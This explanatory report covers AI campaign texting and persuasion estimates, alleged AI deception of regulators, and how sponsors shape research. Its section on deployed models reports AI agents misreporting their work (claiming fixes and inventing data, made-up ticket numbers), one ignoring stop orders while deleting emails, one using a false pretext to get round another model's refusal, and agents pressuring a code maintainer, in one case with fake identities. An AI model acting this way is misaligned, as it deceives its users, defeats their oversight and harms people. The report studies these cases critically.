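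CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns load AI texting systems with approved material and instructions for dealing with voters. One vendor, Vector Political, had sent more than 3 million texts and held more than 35,000 conversations by the end of October, or about one conversation for every 86 texts.

Vendors sometimes give much higher response rates. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that 5–10% of people reply. But Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told KERA that the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both figures could be accurate if the company sends several texts to each person, or if the higher one includes people who reply only to ask the campaign to stop.

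Most people who reply have only a short conversation. KERA News reports that 10–20% of them exchange ten or more texts, though Santalucia says some talk to the AI for hours. The AI's opening message usually has to be brief too. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin texts, advises campaigns to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question.

CBS News reports that campaigns can also receive full transcripts of these conversations, and the AI records which issues voters care about. A campaign could use this information to write better advertisements or decide which voters a human should call. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", told CBS that he used the texts to help people feel listened to. A campaign might therefore consider AI texting worthwhile even if it changed no votes, so the spread of AI texting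 is not good evidence that it changes votes.

### How many votes a texting campaign might win

Low response rates quickly reduce the effect of a persuasive chatbot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a campaign sends AI texts to 100,000 voters.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 100,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 1,700 |
| Switch to the campaign's candidate | 1 in 25 of those who reply | 68 |
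| Still support that candidate a month later | One-third of those who switch | 23 |

The response rate in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) is one campaign's figure from the midterms, taken from CBS News. The other two assumptions come from the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues. In Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand says about one in 25 US participants changed the candidate they said they would vote for.

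The result of 23 votes depends on several further assumptions. Voters who reply to a text must be as attentive and as easy to persuade as paid participants. Changes in voting intention must become votes, although Rand warns that the two are different. Switches must also fade at the same rate as attitudes, and the conversation must take place a month before the election. If it took place the day before, nearly all 68 switches might still hold.

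At Vector Political's response rate of 1.2%, 16 votes would remain, compared with 133 at the 10% that vendors sometimes claim. If, among people who reply, only the 10–20% who exchange ten or more texts could be persuaded as easily as experimental participants, the original 23 votes would fall to between 2 and 5.

Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so 23 switches would change it by 46. That could decide a very close local race, but few other races. To keep 10,000 switched votes under the same assumptions, a campaign would have to text about 44 million people, more than the population of California.

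The calculation also leaves out the 98,300 people who receive a text and do not reply. If the text annoyed one in 4,000 of them enough to make them vote for the opponent instead, the campaign would lose about 25 votes and end up slightly worse off. Survey experiments rarely measure this backlash. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion exposes people to it whether they want it or not, without considering whether they see such outreach as legitimate.

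### Cost and scale

AI can be a cheap way to persuade, even with few replies. In an earlier paper, Chen, Kalla, Le and three co-authors estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Simon notes that these figures include the cost of reaching people.

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the two experiments behind the estimate. In one, 5,150 people watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, chatted with an AI that argued for it, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. The other experiment covered three policies and found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for the human. The researchers then used simulations to estimate costs.

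Both experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. On the immigration question, newer chatbots in the later tests by Chen and colleagues persuaded about one and a half times as many people as an advertisement did. If the cost of getting someone into a conversation stayed the same, that advantage would reduce the estimate to between $32 and $50. But the experiments measured views on policies, so a "persuaded voter" may still vote as before.

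The same researchers found that traditional methods currently scale better, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a political chatbot. A campaign can buy more airtime for an advertisement, and many people will see it without choosing to, but each chatbot conversation needs a willing participant. Once the campaign has texted everyone on its list, it must persuade people who have already ignored it. The average cost per voter could be low for the first few thousand conversations and rise steeply after that. Better models would not remove this limit unless they also made people more willing to reply.

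### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasiveness in experiments does not carry over to the real world. He starts with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the contest with debaters and canvassers. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a technology that beats the best human persuaders, its effects should be visible somewhere. He finds none in the midterms and considers foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT remarkably ineffective.

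As evidence, he cites the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. He also argues that if AI messages had changed minds, voters would have swung late towards the party that sent most of them, and polls would have missed part of the swing. Republicans would then have done better than their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

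The advertisements are a poor test of the experimental results, because they mostly used AI to make pictures, whereas in the experiments an AI answered people's objections and gave them many facts. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that many of the advertisements showed scenes too absurd to believe, and that voters may have found them manipulative. If the advertisements failed to sway voters, that would be evidence about faked images, but only weak evidence about conversations in which an AI gives reasons.

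Both parties used AI for conversations. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that El-Sayed's campaign paid $170,000 to Daisychain, whose AI holds personalised text conversations with voters. El-Sayed won. By Tadepalli's reasoning, if polls had underestimated El-Sayed, that would be evidence that AI texting works. The evidence would be weak because many other things could have helped him, and the same objection applies to the inference from Republican advertising.

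Polling errors also have many causes. Pollsters may misjudge who will turn out, or reach too few of one party's supporters. If AI advertisements had gained Republicans one point and other errors had understated Democrats by five, Democrats would still have beaten their polls by four points. Polls would also have picked up any effect that came before the last interviews, so an advertisement that ran for months could have changed many minds without causing a polling error. And a party that expects to lose may spend more on advertising, which would make advertising look ineffective.

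The effect of AI texting would be almost impossible to detect in such data even if every conversation worked as well as in the laboratory. Under the assumptions above, the texting would change the margin among 100,000 targeted voters by about 0.05 percentage points. A four-point polling error is more than 80 times as large. Tadepalli's claim that AI did not visibly transform the midterms is therefore well supported, but we cannot tell from election results whether the AI failed to persuade people or hardly anyone talked to it.

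Tadepalli favours lack of attention as the explanation. He argues that participants in experiments agree to long conversations and tend to trust the AI, whereas a real canvasser has to keep people from closing the door. Simon likewise says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. This explanation fits the low response rates and Kalla's finding that an open conversation still had a large effect on people who took part. If it is right, the laboratory results could be accurate for people who listen and still be a poor guide to elections.

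A campaign could test this directly by randomising the people who reply to its texts. The AI could argue for the candidate with half of them and only ask the other half which issues they cared about. In an evenly split race, if one in 25 switched, a trial would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, provided they later told a pollster how they had voted. At a response rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to text roughly 290,000 voters, about a tenth of the number of messages Vector Political had sent by October. Comparing everyone who received a text with everyone who didn't would require about 75 million voters in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 23 votes in 100,000.

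## Case reports: did an AI deceive lawmakers or regulators?

There is no known documented case of an AI lying to get a law passed. The claim's origin is unclear, but several true stories contain part of it, and people could easily have combined them.

The closest research is the experiment by Dogra and colleagues on amendments that hide who benefits. The paper's summary warns of agents "manipulating other agents through seemingly neutral language to attain self-serving goals". In the experiment, the models were following the researchers' instructions rather than pursuing a scheme of their own, and they had to fool only another model. The paper's example is an invented firm, Happyheart Corp., that uses stem cells to treat heart disease. An amendment funding research on heart disease would point to the firm, so the model's amendment funds "regenerative medicines" instead, which could pay for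 the same work.

In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), a model wrote letters asking a bill's sponsor for changes that would help a company. The instructions told it to give broader reasons for the changes and not to admit that the company would gain. They also reminded it that companies generally don't want regulation, which made it more likely to ask for something its client would want. Any deceit in these letters came from the person who wrote the instructions. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published the same year, described AI-assisted lobbying as hypothetical, but a retelling could easily leave that out.

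Some news coverage has also exaggerated these cases. KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026) has the headline "20,000 AI-Written Emails Stopped A Law", but the emails were about an air-quality agency's proposed rules, and the company that delivered them denies that AI wrote them. Techdirt's *ChatGPT Dreams Up Fake Studies, Alaska Cites Them* refers to "passing laws" based on invented studies, but the document was a state education board resolution. ChatGPT did write a definition in Arizona's deepfake law, but the legislator who used it said so publicly.

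### Four questions to ask

The claim that an AI lied to get a law passed has several parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Was a statement false?
2. Did an AI produce it, and at whose wish?
3. Did the decision-makers rely on it?
4. Would the outcome have been different without it?

Evidence for one part often does little to establish the others. A chatbot may invent a study that no legislator reads. A lobbyist can forge a letter without AI, and a legislator who believes the letter may still vote as she already intended.

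Who wanted the false statement matters because an AI can also produce one by mistake. If nobody asked for it, investigators need to know whether the AI was trying to mislead anyone.

### The emails to the South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted on two rules meant to shift homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules set targets for heat pumps to reach 30% of sales in 2027 and 90% in 2036, with fees on gas appliances. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

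The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with the fewer than ten comments an agenda item usually draws. It rejected the rules 7 to 5. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

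Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a Campaigns and Elections article sponsored by the campaign's side of the industry, he said the company's work "made the ultimate difference". CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said "we won by one vote". Both men had a business reason to make the campaign sound decisive. Klink later told the *Times* that the emails were an important part of a larger effort, in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

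#### Were the letters false?

An email can deceive regulators about the rules or about who sent it. Opponents often wrongly called the rules a ban on gas appliances, but the published accounts don't show how many of the emails did so. There is better evidence of forgery. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

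If those three are right, at least some of the emails gave a false sender. Five replies are far too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 were forged. The table shows how likely it is that exactly three out of five people would disown their emails, for different true shares of forgeries.

| True share of letters that the named sender would disown | Number out of 20,000 | Chance that 3 of 5 people disown theirs |
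|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3,000 | 2% |
| 30% | 6,000 | 13% |
| 60% | 12,000 | 35% |
| 80% | 16,000 | 20% |
| 95% | 19,000 | 2% |

The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%, so the replies fit a campaign in which most people knowingly took part about as well as one in which hardly anyone did.

Even this wide interval assumes that the five people were a random sample, which they probably weren't, because 167 others did not answer. People alarmed to hear of a letter in their name may be more likely to reply. Others may have ignored the message as a scam because they had never heard of the air district. If everyone had answered, anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 people contacted might have disowned their letters. Some who disown their letters may have clicked a button to send a prepared one and then forgotten about it.

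The district would need around 92 replies to estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points. At the same response rate, it would have to contact about 3,200 people, and the replies could still be unrepresentative.

Staff also noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and that many emails came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address looks suspicious, but a platform might also use one address to send letters for people who had agreed to it.

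The number of emails alone is not evidence of forgery. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 emails would mean a response rate of about 4%, which is within the range that vendors of campaign texts report. Some people may also have written twice, because the district amended the rules halfway through and there was a second round of emails.

#### Did an AI write them, and for whom?

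Futurism reports that CiviClick advertises an automatic message generator that uses AI, with randomised text and unlimited subject lines. But Clevinger has denied that the company used AI in this campaign. He also told the Los Angeles Times that he could not share how the company had generated the comments or identified the people it contacted.

According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district's staff judged the emails suspect after examining their language and metadata, but did not definitively conclude that an AI had written them. Clevinger had boasted that his company sent personalised messages instead of standard form letters. A language model could produce such personalised messages, but so could ordinary software that shuffles prewritten sentences, or constituents who add a few lines of their own.

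CiviClick's drafts, logs and records of consent would probably show who or what wrote the emails and whether the named senders had agreed. An official investigation could demand them, but Takemura reports that none had begun by March 2026. Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* that 22 state and local officials asked for an investigation. The case also prompted a California bill on AI impersonation, SB 1159.

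Klink's role is much clearer. He wanted to defeat the rules, raised the money and hired CiviClick. He did not tell the *Times* who had paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra. Sempra owns Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules, but this does not show that Sempra paid for the emails. If an AI did write them, it was a tool in a human campaign, and nothing suggests that it had its own view on the rules.

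#### Did the board rely on them?

Insiders at the agency told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. They were well placed to see how unusual the volume was, but staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and may have found it easier to blame the defeat on a suspicious campaign than on real opposition. The district's spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had influenced the board.

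Evan George, who supported the rules and watched the meeting online, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

This shows that members cared about what constituents thought, but not that they learned it from the emails. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many opposed the rules. Rodriguez may have heard from angry residents at the meeting, at a town event or in his own inbox. Another member, Janet Nguyen, said the rules would unnecessarily raise the cost of household appliances, a view she could have reached without reading the emails.

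The best evidence would be something a member wrote or said before the emails arrived. If she had been leaning towards yes in April, received thousands of emails in May and then told a colleague she could no longer vote for the rules, it would be reasonable to conclude that she had relied on the emails. No such evidence has become public.

#### Would the rules have passed without them?

For the motion to pass, two of the seven members who voted no would probably have had to change sides. One switch would have made the vote 6–6, and a tied motion normally fails. Clevinger's "one vote" therefore makes the result sound closer than it was, although two votes is still a small margin.

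The answer also depends on whether we imagine removing the forged emails or only the AI. Even if 95% of the emails were forged, the board would still have received about 1,000 genuine ones, more than a hundred times the usual number of comments. If an AI wrote the emails but the senders agreed to them, the campaign could have used form letters without AI. Officials might have given those less weight, but they would have represented the same people.

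Without the email campaign, the rules would have had a better chance, but the members would still have faced the gas company, the local governments and worries about cost. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Any of these could have decided an unsure member's vote.

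It is therefore plausible that the campaign as a whole changed the result, but nobody has shown that forged letters did, and AI's role is unknown. The result was not final, because the board sent the proposals back to a committee.

### Disowned letters in the Bay Area

A similar campaign targeted the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution around San Francisco. In 2025, its board members received emails opposing new pollution rules, sent through Speak4, a platform that advertises custom letters written with AI. The Common Sense Coalition organised the campaign. Sierra Club (2026) describes the coalition as an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66.

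The *San Francisco Chronicle* found ten people who said they had not written the letters in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said his was forged. This is stronger evidence of false letters than the three replies in Southern California, but we can't estimate what share were forged without knowing how many people were asked.

Here too a human organisation wanted the letters sent, and it denies using AI. The published accounts don't report that any board member changed position because of the letters. The case is good evidence that somebody misused residents' names, but only weak evidence that an AI deceived a regulator or changed a rule.

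CiviClick ran a campaign in North Carolina in support of a gas pipeline. Takemura describes how two county commissioners at first believed the emails were real and replied to people they thought were constituents, who said they had not sent the messages and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. The commissioners discovered the problem by replying, as attentive officials normally do.

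### Invented studies in Alaska

Alaska officials admit that an AI produced false statements in a draft resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools, which the state's education department posted in October 2024. Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024) reports that four of the draft's six citations were to studies that did not exist. The journals were real, but the links led to articles on other subjects. The link for a supposed study showing that phone bans improve students' performance led to an article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook".

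A department spokesman, Bryan Zadalis, first described the citations as placeholders. He later said that he had written the draft himself and that the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had put it into an AI system to look for more sources. Bishop said she noticed the mistake before the board met and sent its members correct citations. The board adopted the resolution, although the corrected document still cited an invented 2019 study and its new link led to research on mental health that did not measure academic results.

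Nobody seems to have wanted false citations. Language models often invent plausible references when asked for sources, and an official who wanted to deceive the board would be unlikely to include links that anyone could check. The resolution already argued for restrictions before anyone gave it to the AI, so the AI supplied false support for a position that people had chosen.

There is little evidence that the citations affected the result. At least some of the false information reached board members, but no member is reported to have relied on it. Stremple (2024), in *Alaska joins growing number of states considering crackdown on cellphones in schools*, notes that most American adults supported cellphone bans in middle and high schools. The board would probably have adopted the same resolution with real studies or with none. The decision was also modest, since it told the department to write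 a model policy and did not itself ban phones.

AI was certainly involved in the Alaska case, but there is no sign that anyone, including the AI, was trying to deceive the board. In the two Californian cases, somebody may well have meant to deceive officials, but the campaigns deny that AI was involved.

### Do deployed models deceive without being told to?

None of these cases involves an AI that decided to mislead officials for reasons of its own. But there are many reports of AI systems misleading their users. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London policy institute, counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's users or developers did not intend.

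The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI along with words suggesting deception, shock or fear, and that included an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these out of 9 for evidence of scheming. The researchers kept the 895 that scored at least 5, then removed tests and repeated reports of the same event, leaving 698.

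| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents received a score of 5, the lowest that qualified. This score means that scheming or something related to it seems more likely than an innocent explanation, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about the report. The count also includes disobedience without any deceit. In one serious case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while ignoring orders to stop.

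Most of the reports that do involve deception concern work the AI had not done. An agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair look successful. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user for months that people were reviewing edits the user had suggested to an online encyclopedia, and made up ticket numbers and waiting times. When Google's Gemini refused to provide a transcript of a video, Claude Code tried to get one by saying it was for people with hearing impairments.

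In several cases, part of the evidence is the AI's own confession. CofounderGPT, for example, said it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry". Such confessions are unreliable because a chatbot accused of lying may produce a motive when the user seems to expect one. A program that falsely reports that it finished a task may be trying to satisfy its user, or it may have written the sentence that usually follows such a request.

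#### How far to trust the count

The count depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored the posts. To test it, two experts scored 52 posts by hand. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and the model scored 0.77 with their combined judgement. That is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the events described in the posts happened. At least one report was also about Claude Opus 4.6, so the model was partly judging its own conduct.

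Screenshots are easy to fake, and users may leave out an instruction that explains the AI's behaviour. The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and likely mistakes, and they investigated some cases themselves. They concede that some remaining reports may not be authentic.

The true number could also be much higher. The count includes only incidents that a user noticed, recognised as important and posted about on X with an image or a link. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers, who can check whether a program works. An aide who asks for a summary of a long bill may never notice that the assistant skipped half of it.

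Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period. Common Dreams (2026) describes this as chatbots scheming nearly five times as often, but the study has no figure for total conversations, so it can't show how often chatbots scheme. More people may have been using AI agents, which can delete files and send messages as well as talk. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain the whole rise, though people may still have become better at documenting such incidents.

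Later figures don't suggest a steady rise. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives over 300 for July 2026, nearly double June's total. If the method stayed the same, June's total was well below the 319 recorded in the month to 12 March.

#### From a user's screen to a legislature

The highest-scoring incident comes closest to lobbying. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, which is widely used free software, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of keeping others out. The post put public pressure on someone who could reject the agent's code, much as a campaign might attack a committee chair who blocks a bill. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like the post.

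The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent, without being told to deceive, used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

Inventing supporters to sway a decision is small-scale astroturfing, and an AI could in principle try it on a legislator. But in both cases the agent was trying to get code accepted for a technical task, and one person could reject the code. To change a law, an AI would need a goal that depended on the law. It would also have to keep pursuing that goal through months of hearings and amendments while several members and their staff checked its claims, and no AI is known to have done this.

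The false reports of finished work could reach a legislature much more easily. Suppose an aide asks an AI assistant whether it has checked every cross-reference in a 400-page bill, and it says yes after checking 50 pages. If a legislator relied on that answer and voted for a bill she would otherwise have sent back, the assistant would have deceived a lawmaker and affected a law, even though it was not trying to influence whether the bill passed.

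## Funded research: how sponsors shape it and why audits miss it

Sponsors can also influence legislators by paying for research. The researchers may be honest, but their work usually reaches a legislator through several people, each of whom shortens it.

Suppose a company sells AI tutoring software and wants a state to buy it for schools. It pays university researchers to test whether the software raises maths scores. Their paper names the funder on its last page, describes the pupils and lists the study's limitations. A policy institute summarises the paper in a four-page brief and cites it in a footnote. A head teacher who has read the brief tells a committee that, according to research, AI tutors work. The bill's opening section then states that AI tutoring improves achievement. A legislator reading the bill sees only that sentence, without the funder, the sample size or the number of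 other studies the company paid for.

No known study has followed a real piece of funded research through all these steps into law. The closest evidence is about citations in policy documents. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Papers whose authors had ties to a technology company had about twice the impact of the others on average, and policy documents cited them more often. The companies may have publicised these papers, or the researchers may have had better data. The study's results are consistent with either explanation.

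### Twenty trials of software that doesn't work

Now suppose the tutoring software has no effect, and the company pays for 20 separate trials of it. Researchers usually accept a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Even a sound trial of useless software therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one among 20 is:

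1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

So the company has a 64% chance of getting at least one favourable result to publicise, assuming each trial tests only for an improvement. If the trials test for a change in either direction, half of the false positives will make the software look harmful, and the chance of at least one favourable result falls to 40%. With 59 trials that test only for an improvement, the chance would be 95%.

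Suppose the company publicises one positive trial and never mentions the other 19. An auditor who examines that trial will find real pupils, proper random assignment and calculations that anyone can repeat. She will find no fault in the trial itself, because the problem is how the company chose it, and she can't see that without knowing about the other 19. If she knew about them, she would expect about one false positive in 20 and draw no conclusion from that one positive result. She could also require each trial to meet a stricter threshold of 0.25%, which would bring the chance of any false positive among the 20 down to about 5%.

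The legislator in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows how often the study gives a wrong result and can allow for it, but here she doesn't know that the other trials exist. This is manipulation because the company is deceiving her about the evidence as a whole, even though the data from the published trial are reported truthfully.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A sponsor can mislead policymakers without paying for any research. In 1954, a committee set up by US tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to the industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses computer simulations to find out when this tactic, which it calls selective sharing, can work.

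In one model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. The new one is in fact better. Each scientist who thinks the new one is better tries it on a number of patients and shares the result with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse. He never invents or alters results, and he has no influence on the scientists.

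In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and 20 scientists each try it on 10 patients. On average, the 20 trials together have 20 more successes than failures. But about five of the trials will by chance have fewer than five successes, and those five together have about 16 more failures than successes.

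In this model, evidence changes a policymaker's belief only through the difference between successes and failures. If she hears directly from 10 scientists, she gets 10 more successes than failures from them and 16 more failures than successes from the propagandist. If she started out 25% sure that the new treatment was better, she will now be about 9% sure, whereas without the propagandist she would be about 71% sure. For her belief to move in the right direction despite him, she would need to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists.

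The propagandist benefits here because she may count the same trial twice, once from the scientist and once from him. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the results were broadly similar. In the example, she would need to hear from only nine scientists without the double counting.

Larger trials make selective sharing much harder, because fewer of them give the wrong answer.

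| Patients in each trial | Chance that fewer than half are successes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% |

The same applies to a propagandist who runs his own trials and publishes only the convenient ones. If he can afford to treat 1,000 patients, a single large trial will almost certainly favour the new treatment and leave him with nothing to publish. At the extreme, he could run 1,000 trials with one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. Nobody would take a one-patient trial seriously, but Weatherall and colleagues found that smaller trials always served him better. They also argue that he may do better still by sharing other people's results, which costs less and doesn't make anyone suspicious of the funder.

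Attempts at balance can also slow policymakers' learning. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side, policymakers never learned the truth faster than when the journalist reported two results at random, and often learned it more slowly. A legislative committee that invites one expert from each side might have the same effect, although the model doesn't include hearings.

The policymakers in the model never question why one source sends only bad news about the new treatment. A legislator who knew that a lobbyist had chosen which studies to send could discount them. Weatherall and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence, but warn that some rules for discounting unreliable sources that seem sensible can leave people permanently polarised.

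### Funding researchers who already agree

Sponsors can also change which results researchers produce, without hiding studies or pressuring anyone. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies did this with medicines for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so many doctors expected that suppressing it would save lives.

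Researchers disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. The drugs did suppress them, so companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. These researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and other scientists gradually adopted their method. A large randomised trial that measured deaths later showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

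Morganroth held the same views before he took the companies' money, so an investigation of his integrity would have found little. Another researcher, Robert Winkle, lost his industry contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously.

Holman and Bruner's simulations reproduce this pattern with scientists whose beliefs and choices funding does not change. The scientists use different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by the scientists who use those methods. New scientists tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. Suppose 19 researchers run 75 trials each, and a newcomer has about a 5% chance of learning from any one of them. If the company pays one researcher to run another 100 trials, her chance of training the newcomer rises to over 11%.

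Independent funding can make the problem worse. When a public agency in the simulations funded the most productive scientists, it disproportionately supported those industry had already made productive. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded work when judging applicants. Holman and Bruner expect that real scientists might oppose such a rule.

### How often results suit the sponsor

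The sponsorship effect is the tendency of funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder. The best evidence for it comes from medicine, because most clinical trial reports name their funders and many trials address similar questions. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded drug and medical device studies with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

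Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

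The gap may be larger for food. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a review of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

The one quality advantage Cochrane found in industry-funded studies is not an innocent explanation for why they found more benefits. These studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which means that patients or researchers did not know who was getting which treatment. Better blinding should make it harder for hopeful researchers to see benefits that aren't there. Cochrane found no detectable difference on other standard measures of bias.

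A stronger reply is that companies fund more promising products. A company that has tested a drug in the laboratory and small trials will pay for a large trial only if it expects the drug to work. This choice could explain some of the gap in results, though Cochrane's comparison can't show how much. It doesn't explain why the conclusions of industry-funded studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies did, with a ratio of 0.83 based on only six papers. It is also a less natural explanation for the drinks studies, because milk and fruit juice are not new products that a company can drop after a disappointing test. A drinks company could still choose to study questions likely to have a favourable answer.

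### Ties to technology companies

Researchers have measured technology companies' ties to research much better than the effect of those ties on findings. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample of social-media papers, 49% had at least one author with a tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that was recent enough to disclose under the journal's rules. Only 20% revealed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

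Bak-Coleman and colleagues define a tie broadly. It includes writing a paper with a company's employee in the previous three to five years, even if the company paid nothing and the new paper is about a rival's platform. So although half of the papers had ties, companies did not necessarily influence half of the findings. The researchers did not test whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions.

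Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms' own networks and dynamics work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame users rather than its product, but it could also arise if companies hired or worked with people who already studied users. Tobacco companies once funded sound, useful research on asbestos and lung cancer that also drew attention away from cigarettes.

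Influence is similarly concentrated in AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers receive more citations and increasingly cite one another. Citation counts measure attention, so they can't show whether the papers favour their funders. Some industry ties directly concern legislation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies.

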